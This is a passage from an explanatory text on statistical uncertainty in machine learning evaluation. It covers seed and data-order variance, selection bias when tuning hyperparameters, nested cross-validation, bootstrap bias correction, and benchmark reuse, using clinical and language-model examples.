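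The interaction can be large. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the loss of small language models with 300 million parameters, using five runs for each condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. The first two variances add up to about 1.6 times the variance from changing both. A standard deviation from five runs has an error of about a third, but the pattern agrees with other evidence. Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit in the initial weights led to as much disagreement between trained networks as changing every source of randomness. Jordan replicated their result, although it depended on the length of training. If any small disturbance can change the course of training, one source produces most of the variance and a second adds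 little.

This also explains why studies disagree about which source matters most. Jordan lists three such studies. One, which used a learning rate below the optimum, found a larger effect from initialization. In another, fixing the data order made no difference. In the third, by Bouthillier and colleagues, data order had the larger effect. A ranking of sources may hold only for the model, task and training settings studied.

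### Randomizing more sources makes an average more precise

Suppose a researcher trains a model $k$ times and averages the scores to estimate how good the learning algorithm is. Bouthillier and colleagues show that holding as much as possible fixed across the runs makes the average less precise.

To see why, write the score of run $i$ as

$$R_i = \mu + C + e_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected score, $C$ is the effect of the choices that all runs share, and $e_i$ is the effect of the choices that vary from run to run. Assume that these effects are independent, with variances $\tau^2$ and $s^2$. Averaging reduces the variance of the $e_i$ but does nothing to $C$, which is the same in every run:

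$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar R) = \tau^2 + \frac{s^2}{k}.$$

Because any two runs share $C$, their scores have a correlation of $\rho = \tau^2/(\tau^2 + s^2)$. If $\sigma^2 = \tau^2 + s^2$ is the variance of a single run, the same formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar R) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The first term shrinks as the number of runs grows, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. Randomizing another source moves its variance from $\tau^2$ to $s^2$. This doesn't make a single run more precise, but it makes the runs less correlated, so their average becomes more precise.

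For example, suppose the data split contributes a variance of 2 (in squared percentage points), the configuration search 1, and the initial weights 1. A single run then has a variance of 4, or a standard error of 2 points. The table gives the standard error for an average of ten runs.

| What varies between the ten runs | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 3 + 1/10 = 3.1 | 1.76 points |
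| Initial weights and data split | 1 + 3/10 = 1.3 | 1.14 points |
| Initial weights, data split and search | 4/10 = 0.4 | 0.63 points |

Holding sources of variance fixed also hides the problem. If only the initial weights vary, the ten scores have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the researcher would calculate a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ points, which is less than a fifth of the correct figure.

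Repeating everything is expensive because each repetition needs its own configuration search. If a search tries 200 configurations, then 100 full repetitions take about 20,000 fits, whereas one search followed by 100 fits takes 300. In the experiments of Bouthillier and colleagues, the full version took 1,070 hours and the cheap one 21, a 51-fold saving. They compared the precision of different cheap averages by repeating each 20 times:

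- Varying only the initial weights was at best as precise as two full repetitions, however many runs they averaged.

- Varying only the data splits was as precise as 2 to 10 full repetitions, depending on the task.

- Varying everything except the search was as precise as 2 to 100.

The last option takes no more computation than the first, so there is little reason to vary only the initial weights. The study's rule for declaring one algorithm better than another also uses the last option. However, the shared configuration remains a source of error, and this option matched the full version only on the protein task, where the search caused relatively little variance. Even the full version reuses one data set for all its splits, so its average still depends on which records happened to be in that data set.

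An average can also hide occasional bad runs, so Lehmann and Paromau (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, recommend estimating quantiles of the scores, such as the accuracy that only one run in ten falls below. They generated reference distributions from 500 to 1,000 runs per setting and concluded that 10 to 25 runs are enough for useful inference. In one example, an image classifier had a mean accuracy of 87.4% when the seed of the configuration search varied and 87.2% when the seed of the augmentation varied. The intervals for the 10% quantile were further apart, at 87.0–87.3% and 86.0–86.8%. But each set of runs varied only one source of randomness, so the intervals leave out any variance from the sources held fixed.

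### How much depends on the performance measure

Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, use the law of total variance to split the uncertainty of a performance estimate into a model component (training variability) and a validation component (evaluation noise). For their example, they took the heart-attack data that Riley and colleagues had used to refit a model 500 times, and fitted a logistic regression for death within 30 days to 1,231 patients from one region (99 deaths). They tested it on 1,717 patients from another region (95 deaths).

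Their method draws 5,000 sets of coefficients from a normal distribution instead of refitting the model. The distribution is centred on the estimated coefficients, and its spread reflects the limited size of the development sample. For each set, the method computes the performance measure on the test patients and that measure's usual sampling variance. The variance of the 5,000 performance values is the model component, and the average of the 5,000 sampling variances is the validation component.

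| Measure | Estimate | Conventional 95% interval | Interval with model uncertainty | Model's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.054 | 0.037 to 0.055 | 12% |
| Net benefit, 10% threshold | 0.015 | 0.006 to 0.024 | 0.005 to 0.025 | 26% |
| c-statistic | 0.780 | 0.732 to 0.828 | 0.718 to 0.842 | 36% |
| Net benefit, 2% threshold | 0.0010 | just below 0 to 0.0027 | −0.0013 to 0.0033 | 58% |
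| Mean calibration | −0.017 | −0.027 to −0.007 | −0.037 to 0.002 | 73% |
| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.91 to 1.34 | 0.67 to 1.58 | 78% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Net benefit counts the patients whom the model correctly selects for treatment, minus a penalty for false alarms, and is compared with the result of treating everyone or no one. Mean calibration is the observed death rate minus the average predicted risk. The calibration slope is 1 if the predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 if they are too extreme.

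These measures respond differently to changes in the coefficients. If every coefficient were 20% larger, the model would rank the patients in the same order, so the c-statistic would not change, but the calibration slope would fall by a sixth. With any plausible coefficients, the Brier score depends heavily on which test patients happened to die. A team that cares about ranking patients would therefore gain most from a larger validation sample, while a team that wants to tell patients their risk might do better to collect more development data.

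The shares also depend on the sample sizes. Sadatsafavi and colleagues repeated the analysis with development and validation samples of 680 to 20,415 patients. When the two samples were the same size, the validation component dominated for the Brier score, c-statistic and net benefit, but the two components were roughly equal for calibration. The example assumes that the developers chose their predictors and type of model in advance. If they had used the data to make these choices, the model component would probably have been larger.

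### Does training variability matter for a fixed model?

Conventional validation treats the model as finished, so only evaluation noise matters. Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't apply when someone else supplies the model, because the test data are then the only remaining source of variation.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues agree that a validation study must assess the model in the form people will use, but they argue that it should also treat the model as the output of a random process, or "pipeline". Doctors already distrust models from small samples, which would make no sense if only the final equation mattered. Adopting a model also requires a hospital to train staff and change its procedures, and popular models often go through several versions, so a guideline committee would want to know whether the next version could perform very differently. They therefore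 recommend reporting both intervals, with the share of each component.

Much of this dispute is about which quantity to estimate. The conventional interval is for the performance of the published equation. The wider interval is for the performance of the model the developers would have obtained from unlimited development data, which the published equation only approximates.

The mean calibration in the table shows that the published equation overestimated the risk of death by 1.7 percentage points on average. The conventional interval for this error excludes zero, but the wider interval includes it. A hospital that used the wider interval to judge this equation might conclude that it had no clear fault, despite good evidence that it overestimates risk in these patients. The conventional interval seems right for deciding whether to use a particular model. The wider one is useful for deciding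 whether to develop the model further, or whether to trust the method that produced it.

### Pretraining language models more than once

Developers pretrain language models on a large body of text, then fine-tune them on smaller data sets. Pretraining is so expensive that most developers do it once per configuration, so evidence on how much results vary between pretraining runs comes mainly from small models.

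van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new pretraining runs, which together with five existing ones gave ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seeds changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds of the same size. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at the largest size, which had sudden spikes in their training loss and ended with lower accuracy. A developer who had trained only one model of that size could have got one of these without knowing that it was unusual.

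Models trained with different seeds had similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This resembles Jordan's finding that networks of nearly equal quality make different errors.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports less reassuring results for models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, were relatively stable. Some of the variation on other benchmarks may come from their limited number of questions, but it still makes it hard to choose between two architectures based on one run of each.

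Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to measure this variation with less compute. They trained 20 models with one billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, which took 23,000 GPU hours. They compared the spread between these models with the spread between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. They measure noise as the standard deviation of the scores of the last few checkpoints in a single run, divided by the mean of those scores.

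Across benchmarks, this measure correlated strongly with the noise from initialization ($R^2 = 0.82$) and from data order ($R^2 = 0.86$). The measure needs no additional training, so Heineman and colleagues could also apply it to a model with 32 billion parameters. The noise for that model was 0.3% of the average score on HellaSwag, 1.2% on the knowledge test MMLU, 3.7% on the programming test HumanEval and 8.9% on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

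These figures help identify noisy benchmarks, but they do not replace error bars from retraining. A high correlation shows that the same benchmarks are noisy by both measures, but the two kinds of noise can still differ in size. The checkpoints of one run also share their initial weights and most of their training history, so the spread between them misses any effect common to the whole run, such as lasting damage from a loss spike.

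Some researchers repeat only their most important configuration. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training on artificial data before ordinary text improves a language model. The experiments with three billion parameters used about 1.07 trillion tokens in total, which was too many to repeat every experiment, so only the key configuration has three seeds. On a test of retrieving text word for word, the loss fell by 0.033 on average but rose for one of the three seeds, so a single run could have suggested that the artificial data helped or that it hurt.

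### Fine-tuning

Scores can vary more between fine-tuning runs than the effects that researchers want to detect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. The usual sampling error for their 1,000 test questions, plus or minus 3.4 points, does not include this variation.

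With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds, they calculated that they would need about 11 seeds for each recipe to detect their largest effect (6.3 points) with 90% probability, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources for either. Even these seed counts are uncertain, because a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very imprecise. If the scores were normally distributed, its 95% interval would run from about 2 to 28 points. Two scores near 76 and one far below also look more like an occasional failure than like normal variation, and three runs are too few to estimate how often such failures happen.

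The amount of variation depends on what the test measures. In the same three runs, the models differed in accuracy but reasoned in Greek equally consistently. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which also used three seeds, found moderate variation in measures of cognitive bias and somewhat less in MMLU scores. Some seeds gave bias scores near zero where others gave much higher ones, but scores averaged over the seeds correlated strongly with those of the original fine-tuned models.

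Fine-tuning runs normally start from the same pretrained model, as in the BERT experiments of Bouthillier and colleagues. The pretrained weights are then a choice shared by all the runs, like $C$ in the formula for the average. More fine-tuning seeds can show how reliably a method works on that model, but not how it would have worked if pretraining had turned out differently.

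## Bias and variance from selecting a model

Choosing the configuration with the best validation score makes a study's result more variable and makes that score an optimistic estimate of the configuration's performance. The hospital example shows how large this bias can be.

### The best of 100 noisy scores

Suppose that all 100 of the hospital team's configurations have a true error of 20%, and that each validation score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. The team keeps the configuration with the lowest score. The lowest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations, or 7 points, below the mean. The chosen configuration will therefore have a validation error of about 13%, but its error rate on new patients will still be 20%.

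The optimism grows slowly with the number of configurations. The selected configuration's estimated error rate would be 15.6% with 10 configurations and 10.8% with 1,000.

The bias doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Let $m_i$ be the validation error of configuration $i$, and $\mu_i$ its average over repetitions of the study. The lowest score is never above any single score, so its average cannot be above any $\mu_i$:

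$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i m_i\big] \le \min_i \mu_i.$$

*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues, 2017) uses Jensen's inequality to derive the bias caused by selecting a model. According to the paper, the size of the bias depends on the number of configurations, the sample size, the correlation between the scores, and how far the best configuration is ahead of the rest.

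Correlation between the scores reduces the bias. The team scores all its configurations on the same 200 patients, so if those patients are unusually hard to diagnose, all the scores rise together. A shift that affects every score equally doesn't change which configuration wins. If the noise in any two scores has correlation $\rho$, only the remaining noise, with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, can make one configuration look better than another. With $\rho = 0.8$, this standard deviation is 1.3 points instead of 2.8, and the winner's apparent error rate is 16.8%.

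Real differences between configurations also reduce it. Suppose that their true errors vary around 20% with a standard deviation of $s$, and that the noise is independent. The winner's apparent lead over the average configuration is then about $2.5\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, of which only the fraction

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

is real. With $s = 2$ points, the winner appears to be 8.7 points better than average, but only a third of that lead is real. If a single configuration had a true error of 5% and the rest 20%, it would win almost every time, and its score would have almost no optimism.

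| 100 configurations | Winner's apparent error | Winner's true error | Lowest true error among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent noise | 12.9% | 20% | 20% |
| Equally good, noise correlated at 0.8 | 16.8% | 20% | 20% |
| True errors vary by 2 points, independent noise | 11.3% | 17.1% | 15.0% |
| True errors vary by 2 points, noise correlated at 0.8 | 14.1% | 15.8% | 15.0% |

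### A biased report and a worse choice

Selecting a model on noisy scores biases the reported error when the team publishes the winner's apparent error. It can also lead to a worse choice, because the winner may not be the best configuration. In the third row of the table, the reported error is 5.8 points too low, and the winner's true error is 2.1 points higher than that of the best configuration. If all the configurations are equally good, the choice doesn't increase the true error, but the reported error is still far too low.

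A fresh test set corrects the selected model's reported performance, but it doesn't improve the choice of model. To choose well, the team needs scores with little noise. If every configuration's score were 5 points too high, the team would make the same choice as with perfect scores. For this reason, Cawley and Talbot (2010) argue in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that a selection criterion needs low variance at least as much as low bias.

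They demonstrated this with one fixed training set of 256 artificial examples and 100 random validation sets of 64 examples each. Depending on the validation set, the selected hyperparameters produced models ranging from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. With validation sets of 256 examples, the selected values clustered much more tightly around the best values.

### Tuning on data without a signal

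Bias in a reported error is easiest to see when the data contain nothing to learn. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) simulated studies that classify patients by gene activity. They generated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random features with the same distribution in both classes. Every classifier has a true error of 50% on such data.

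Varma and Simon tuned two classifiers. The first, shrunken centroids, pulls each class's average profile towards the overall mean, then assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average. Its one hyperparameter sets the strength of the pull, and they chose the value with the lowest ten-fold cross-validation error. The second, a support vector machine, separates two classes by the widest possible margin. They chose its two hyperparameters from a grid by leave-one-out cross-validation. They then fitted each tuned classifier to all 40 samples and tested it on 20,000 new ones.

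The data sets were pure noise, so the true error was 50% for both classifiers. The lowest cross-validation error nevertheless averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine. In more than a fifth of the data sets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low, and a researcher with one of them could have reported a useful test for a disease.

Varma and Simon then repeated the entire search inside an outer loop of leave-one-out cross-validation. For shrunken centroids, the average error estimate rose to 54.2%. They attribute the excess over 50% to the loss of one training sample, but the classes did not differ in these data, so more samples would not help. A likelier cause is that leaving out one sample leaves 19 of its class and 20 of the other, which biases the classifier slightly towards the wrong class. In a further simulation, ten of the features differed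 between the classes. The outer loop gave an error estimate of 35.3% for the support vector machine, compared with a true error of 32.0%.

### Tuning past the best configuration

Varma and Simon's simulations on data without a signal show how misleading a reported error can be, but on such data no choice of model can be worse than another. Cawley and Talbot also examined whether selection can lead to a worse model. They drew 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples with two features, and fitted a kernel classifier, which bases its predictions on how similar a new example is to the training examples. An optimizer adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validation error. That error fell throughout the search, but the true test error fell for only about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose as the hyperparameters began to fit chance patterns in the sample.

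The simple version of the classifier uses one scale for all features when it measures similarity, and the flexible version tunes a separate scale for each. Since the simple version is a special case of the flexible one, the flexible one should do at least as well if the tuning is perfect. But in a comparison on 13 standard benchmarks, the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of them, and the flexible one on only one. On a heart-disease benchmark with 13 features and 170 training patients, the flexible version had the better tuning score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version.

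Cawley and Talbot also measured how much two common shortcuts bias the reported error. One is to tune once on all the data, then run cross-validation with the chosen hyperparameters fixed. On all 13 benchmarks, this gave a lower estimated error than tuning separately in every fold, by 0.02 to 1.19 points, even with only two hyperparameters to tune. These biases are much smaller than those Varma and Simon found in data with 40 samples and no signal, but they are often as large as the differences between good classifiers.

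The other shortcut was to tune on the first five of 100 data splits and use the median hyperparameter values for all 100. When Cawley and Talbot tuned three classifiers separately on every split, their average ranks were between 1.92 and 2.08, with no significant difference. When they used the shortcut for one classifier, its average rank improved to 1.23 and it appeared significantly better than the other two. Part of the advantage came from test records that had already influenced the tuning. The rest came from taking the median of five searches, which varies less than the result of a single search.

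### How often overtuning happens

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give the worse choice a formal definition. At any point in a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Let $\lambda_t^*$ be the incumbent after $t$ configurations and $\mathrm{test}(\lambda_t^*)$ its true error. Overtuning is the difference between the current incumbent and the best earlier one:

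$$\mathrm{ot}_t = \mathrm{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \mathrm{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*).$$

To compare searches, they divide this by the largest true improvement that any incumbent made over the first configuration:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{ot}}_t = \frac{\mathrm{ot}_t}{\mathrm{test}(\lambda_1^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \mathrm{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)}.$$

Suppose the hospital's first configuration has a true error of 25%, a later incumbent reaches 19%, and the final one has 20.5%. Overtuning is 1.5 points, a quarter of the 6-point gain, so relative overtuning is 0.25. A value of 1 means the search has lost the whole gain. Schneider and colleagues call anything above 1 severe, because the team would have done better to keep its first configuration.

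They distinguish overtuning from optimism, which they call meta-overfitting, and from test regret, which compares the winner with every configuration the search tried. The 2.1 points lost in the third row of the table above are test regret. A search can have a lot of optimism without any overtuning if each new incumbent is truly better than the last.

In seven published studies that recorded both validation and test errors for every configuration, about 60% of the searches had no overtuning by this definition, 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain, and 10% had severe overtuning. The rates varied widely between studies. One that tuned small neural networks had almost no overtuning, while two studies of tabular data had overtuning in more than half of their searches and severe overtuning in more than 15%.

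These percentages leave out about 38.5% of the searches, in which no incumbent improved on the first configuration by more than 0.001 (for accuracy, a tenth of a percentage point), because the relative measure is unstable when its denominator is close to zero. The 10% with severe overtuning are therefore only about 6% of all searches. However, the exclusion also removes searches in which every later incumbent was worse than the first, so the true share of harmful searches may be higher. The definition also biases the measure toward overstating overtuning, because it picks the lowest of several test errors, each measured on a finite test set, and that value is likely to be low partly by chance.

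One of the seven studies varied its conditions systematically, so Schneider and colleagues could use it to look for causes of overtuning. It contains 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on ten data sets. Using five-fold cross-validation instead of a single hold-out reduced the odds of overtuning by about a quarter, and repeating it five times reduced them by nearly 40%. Using 5,000 records instead of 500 almost halved the odds. The odds were five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a penalized linear model. Longer searches increased the odds at first, but the effect levelled off.

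In the same analysis, with 500 records, a single hold-out and accuracy as the measure, the bias in the reported performance (final optimism) was nearly three times as large as the loss from choosing badly (test regret). Optimism was about 3.0 points and regret about 1.1 for the linear model, compared with 5.1 and 1.8 for CatBoost. Repeated cross-validation lowered the optimism by 2.8 points and the regret by 0.7.

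### Nested cross-validation for tuning

The hospital team could avoid a biased report by testing its winner once on its 200 test patients, but that estimate would be noisy. Nested cross-validation lets every record take a turn in the test set. (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani use nesting for a different purpose, to construct confidence intervals.) With ten outer folds, the procedure for the hospital would be:

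1. Set aside one fold of 100 patients.

2. Run the whole search on the other 900. An inner cross-validation on these patients scores all 100 configurations and picks the best.

3. Fit the chosen configuration to the 900 patients and measure its error on the 100 set aside.

4. Do the same for the other nine folds and average the ten errors. This is the estimate to report.

5. Run the search once more on all 1,000 patients to get the model for the clinic.

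According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Stone was the first to separate cross-validation for choosing a model from cross-validation for assessing it, which is the distinction behind the two loops.

The outer folds may select different configurations, which is acceptable because the estimate is for the learning algorithm, and that includes the search. Eve and colleagues argue on the same grounds that if a procedure tunes only on its training data, the effect of selecting on noisy scores is part of its performance and not a bias to remove. If the inner search often picks a bad configuration, the outer folds will correctly show a higher error. The winning inner score is still optimistic, so the team must not report it as the procedure's error. In simulations from *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under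 model uncertainty*, a paper on models that predict chemical activity from molecular structure, the outer estimate was unbiased for its training size, but selection made the inner estimate untrustworthy.

The main objection to nested cross-validation is the amount of computation it needs. Tsamardinos and colleagues count $K^2C + K + 1$ fits, including the final model, for $K$ folds and $C$ configurations. For the hospital, with nine inner folds, that is 10,011 fits, compared with 1,001 without nesting.

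Nested cross-validation is feasible in large studies when the models are simple. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used five outer and five inner folds to predict 484 outcomes in the lives of American families, with up to 15,160 models for each outcome. A full run took 959 hours of computing time, which they spread over many machines to finish in about four days. They developed their procedure on half of their 4,242 families and plan to run the final version once on the other half. This is sensible because they had refined their preprocessing and hyperparameter ranges by hand to improve performance, and nested cross-validation can repeat only the automatic part of a search.

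### Choosing a classifier without nesting

A team that only wants to choose a good classifier may not need an unbiased estimate of its performance. In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) compared nested cross-validation with what they call flat cross-validation, which uses the same scores to tune algorithms and to choose between them.

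Wainer and Cawley split each of 115 two-class data sets in half six times. They used one half to select a classifier with each method and the other half as the test set. With three strong candidates (random forests, support vector machines and gradient boosting), the two methods selected the same classifier in 71% of cases. With 12 candidates, they did so in 62% of cases, compared with 8% expected from random choice. When the selections differed, the difference in test accuracy was usually smaller than the error of the nested estimate, which Wainer and Cawley take as the threshold for practical relevance. That threshold is rather generous, since a loss can be smaller than the noise in one estimate and still be real. But nested scores are noisy too, and for a single application a small loss may well be acceptable if it greatly reduces computation.

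Wainer and Cawley note that their result has limits, since their algorithms had at most three hyperparameters each. Flat cross-validation works for choosing between candidates because the optimism in its estimates is similar for every candidate and largely cancels out. A candidate with many more hyperparameters than the others, like the flexible kernel in the 2010 study, will have a more optimistic estimate and may be chosen for that reason alone.

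The result also does not apply to research that aims to show one algorithm is better than another. Averaged over the data sets, nested cross-validation ranked gradient boosting third of the 12 algorithms, but flat cross-validation ranked it first, possibly because it had one more hyperparameter than the algorithms closest to it in performance. The hospital could therefore use flat cross-validation to choose among a few simple classifiers, but it would still need other data or a correction to report the chosen classifier's error.

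### Correcting the selected score with the bootstrap

Tsamardinos and colleagues propose a correction that needs no additional training. Ordinary cross-validation already produces a prediction for every patient from every configuration, each from a model that did not train on that patient. For the hospital, these predictions form a table with 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The method, bootstrap bias corrected cross-validation, works as follows:

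1. Draw 1,000 rows from the table with replacement.

2. Find the configuration with the lowest error on those rows.

3. Compute that configuration's error on the rows that the draw missed.

4. Repeat this several hundred times or more and average the errors from step 3.

Each repetition selects the model that performs best on some patients and scores it on others, so luck in the first group doesn't carry over to the second. The procedure repeats only the selection, which causes the optimism, without refitting the models.

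In simulations with 20 to 1,000 records and 50 to 2,000 configurations, the winning configuration's uncorrected score overstated accuracy by as much as 17 points. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap correction was slightly pessimistic, with estimates lower than those of nested cross-validation by 1.3 points on average and by 3.4 points at worst, with 20 records. One reason may be that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct records, so selecting the winner from it is less reliable than selecting from the full data. On small samples from nine real data sets, with 610 configurations, both methods had low bias, although the bootstrap correction remained somewhat optimistic on one data set. An earlier shortcut by Tibshirani and Tibshirani, which estimates the bias from each fold separately, corrected too little on the smallest samples and too much on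 larger ones.

*Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a faster variant that resamples whole folds instead of individual records. In its comparison of nine methods, the variant matched the original, and both outperformed the other seven. The comparison used JADBio, a commercial tool for automated machine learning, and three of the four authors work for the company that sells it.

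They also cite the earlier simulations as evidence that the uncorrected bias is below one percentage point with 1,000 records, however many configurations there are. This depends on how much the configurations differ in true accuracy, which had standard deviations of about 4 to 12 points in those simulations. If the hospital had 100 equally good configurations with independent noise, the optimistic bias would be about 3 points even with all 1,000 patients in the cross-validation. Since the correction takes almost no extra work, there is little reason to skip it at that size.

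The correction assumes a fixed list of configurations, but some searches use early results to decide what to try next. With different patients, those searches would have tried different configurations. Resampling the table cannot reproduce how the search chooses configurations, but nested cross-validation can.

### Reshuffling the splits

Nested cross-validation and the bootstrap correction improve the reported performance estimate but don't change which configuration is chosen. In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the choice by giving every configuration its own random split into training and validation data. This is counterintuitive because a common split tests every configuration on the same patients, and the resulting correlation between scores makes the best configuration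 more likely to be selected, as in the last row of the table of 100 configurations.

But the correlation is usually strongest between similar configurations. On a particular set of validation patients, a whole region of poor hyperparameter values may score better than everything near the true optimum. If each configuration has its own split, the scores near the optimum vary more independently, and there is a good chance that at least one of them is low enough to be selected. Nagler and colleagues describe this as a hedge against the worst case.

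In their theory for large samples, reshuffling a hold-out split multiplies the covariance between two scores by $\alpha$, the fraction of records used for validation, because two random validation sets share only that fraction of their records. The variance of each score stays the same, so with the usual 20% the correlation falls to a fifth. In K-fold cross-validation, every record is used for validation once whatever the split, so reshuffling has almost no effect. The theory also predicts that reshuffling helps when many configurations are nearly as good as the best and their noise is only weakly correlated. Reshuffling does harm when the noise is strongly correlated, because a common split then ranks the configurations almost perfectly.

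The experiments covered ten data sets, four learning algorithms and 500 random configurations per search. When the search optimized the c-statistic, reshuffled hold-out produced final models about as good as those from ordinary five-fold cross-validation, while fitting a fifth as many models. For log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, reshuffling usually made the result worse in small samples.

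Schneider and colleagues also found mixed results when they reanalysed these searches. Over all conditions, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning. For hold-out with the c-statistic, it cut the odds of overtuning by about 23% and the test regret by 0.006 on the measure's scale from 0 to 1, but it also widened the gap between the winner's validation and test scores by 0.055. Reshuffling here led to better choices but made the winning score even more misleading, so a team that uses it has even more need of a separate estimate.

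### Reusing a public test set

If a thousand teams test their models on the same public benchmark and readers look only at the top of the leaderboard, the community is selecting a model on the test set. The test set then serves as a validation set, even if each team used it only once.

In practice, the damage may be smaller than this suggests. Schneider and colleagues report that Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little evidence of substantial overfitting in competitions on Kaggle, a platform where entrants can repeatedly test their models on a public test set. One possible explanation is that large test sets limit the bias. With 10,000 test examples and an error of 20%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, so the best of 1,000 equally good models with independent noise would appear only about 1.3 points better than it is. With 200 examples, the difference would be about 9 points.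 Correlation between the models' errors would reduce both figures.

Competitors can gain more if they use their scores to decide what to try next. Schneider and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Schröder and colleagues on 64 data sets, which separated the optimism from picking the final winner from the optimism that builds up as a guided search adapts to the validation data. Larger validation sets reduced the optimism from picking the winner, but the optimism from adapting could persist. The study covered automated tuning, so it doesn't show how strongly human competitors adapt to a public test set.

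A developer might privately test 20 variants of a language model on a benchmark and publish only the best result. On 500 tasks with a success rate near 50%, each score has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If the variants were equally good and their noise independent, the published score would be about 4.2 points too high on average. If their noise had a correlation of 0.8, it would still be about 1.9 points too high. A competitor that tested only one model would not get this advantage, and a reader who sees one score from each developer cannot tell which was the best of many.

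Choosing the best of 20 variants is a reasonable way to develop a product, but the developer needs to score the chosen variant again on new tasks before publishing the result. If no new tasks are available, the developer could publish all 20 variants' results on each task so that anyone can apply the bootstrap correction.

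## Uncertainty from how the pipeline is built

Teams that prepare data by hand often keep no count of the configurations they try, unlike a developer that knows it tested 20 variants. Suppose the hospital team fills in missing cholesterol values with the average and gets a disappointing validation error. It switches to the median, then drops three patients with extreme blood pressure and gets a better score. The team has compared three configurations, but its paper will probably describe only the last.

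### Preprocessing choices as hyperparameters

*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) calls such choices preprocessing hyperparameters. Some are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to take the logarithm of a feature, and others have many options. A team could replace a missing value with the mean, the median or a random draw from the observed values, and could use a filter to keep the 10 or the 20 most predictive features. The order of the steps also matters. If two patients have cholesterol values of 150 and 350 and a third value is missing, mean imputation fills in 250. If the team takes logarithms first, mean imputation fills in a value equivalent to about 229 on the original scale.

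The hyperparameters of a learning algorithm are usually arguments of one function, with defaults and a range of allowed values. Preprocessing options are spread over many packages and often have no default, so including them in an automated search takes more programming skill. Sauer and colleagues think that many users therefore try them by hand, often without realizing that this is tuning, and don't report it. Since nested cross-validation can repeat only the automatic part of a search, a team that tunes by hand needs test records that it never touched while experimenting.

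Some teams do automate the search. Cantrell and colleagues combined 2 ways of scaling, 10 ways of selecting features and 17 types of model into up to 340 pipelines, and chose among them using nested cross-validation. For 31% of their 484 life outcomes, the chosen pipeline scored worse than a regression on a single feature, even though that regression was one of the candidates. They attribute this to the difficulty of selecting a pipeline in such data. But most differences were tiny, with a median of 0.01 in favour of the chosen pipeline on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. Noise in the final scores would therefore also put the single-feature regression ahead fairly often.

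The performance measure is also a choice. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 data sets using six common measures. On 31% of the data sets, which model performed better depended on the measure. A team that computes all six measures and reports the most favorable one has made a selection, just as if it had picked the best of six models.

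Sauer and colleagues advise against tuning any choice that changes what the model predicts. If the hospital tried several definitions of heart disease and kept the one with the lowest error, it might only have picked a definition that is easier to predict. Dropping unusual patients from the test set similarly makes the task easier, but the clinic will still have to treat those patients.

### Steps that learn from the data

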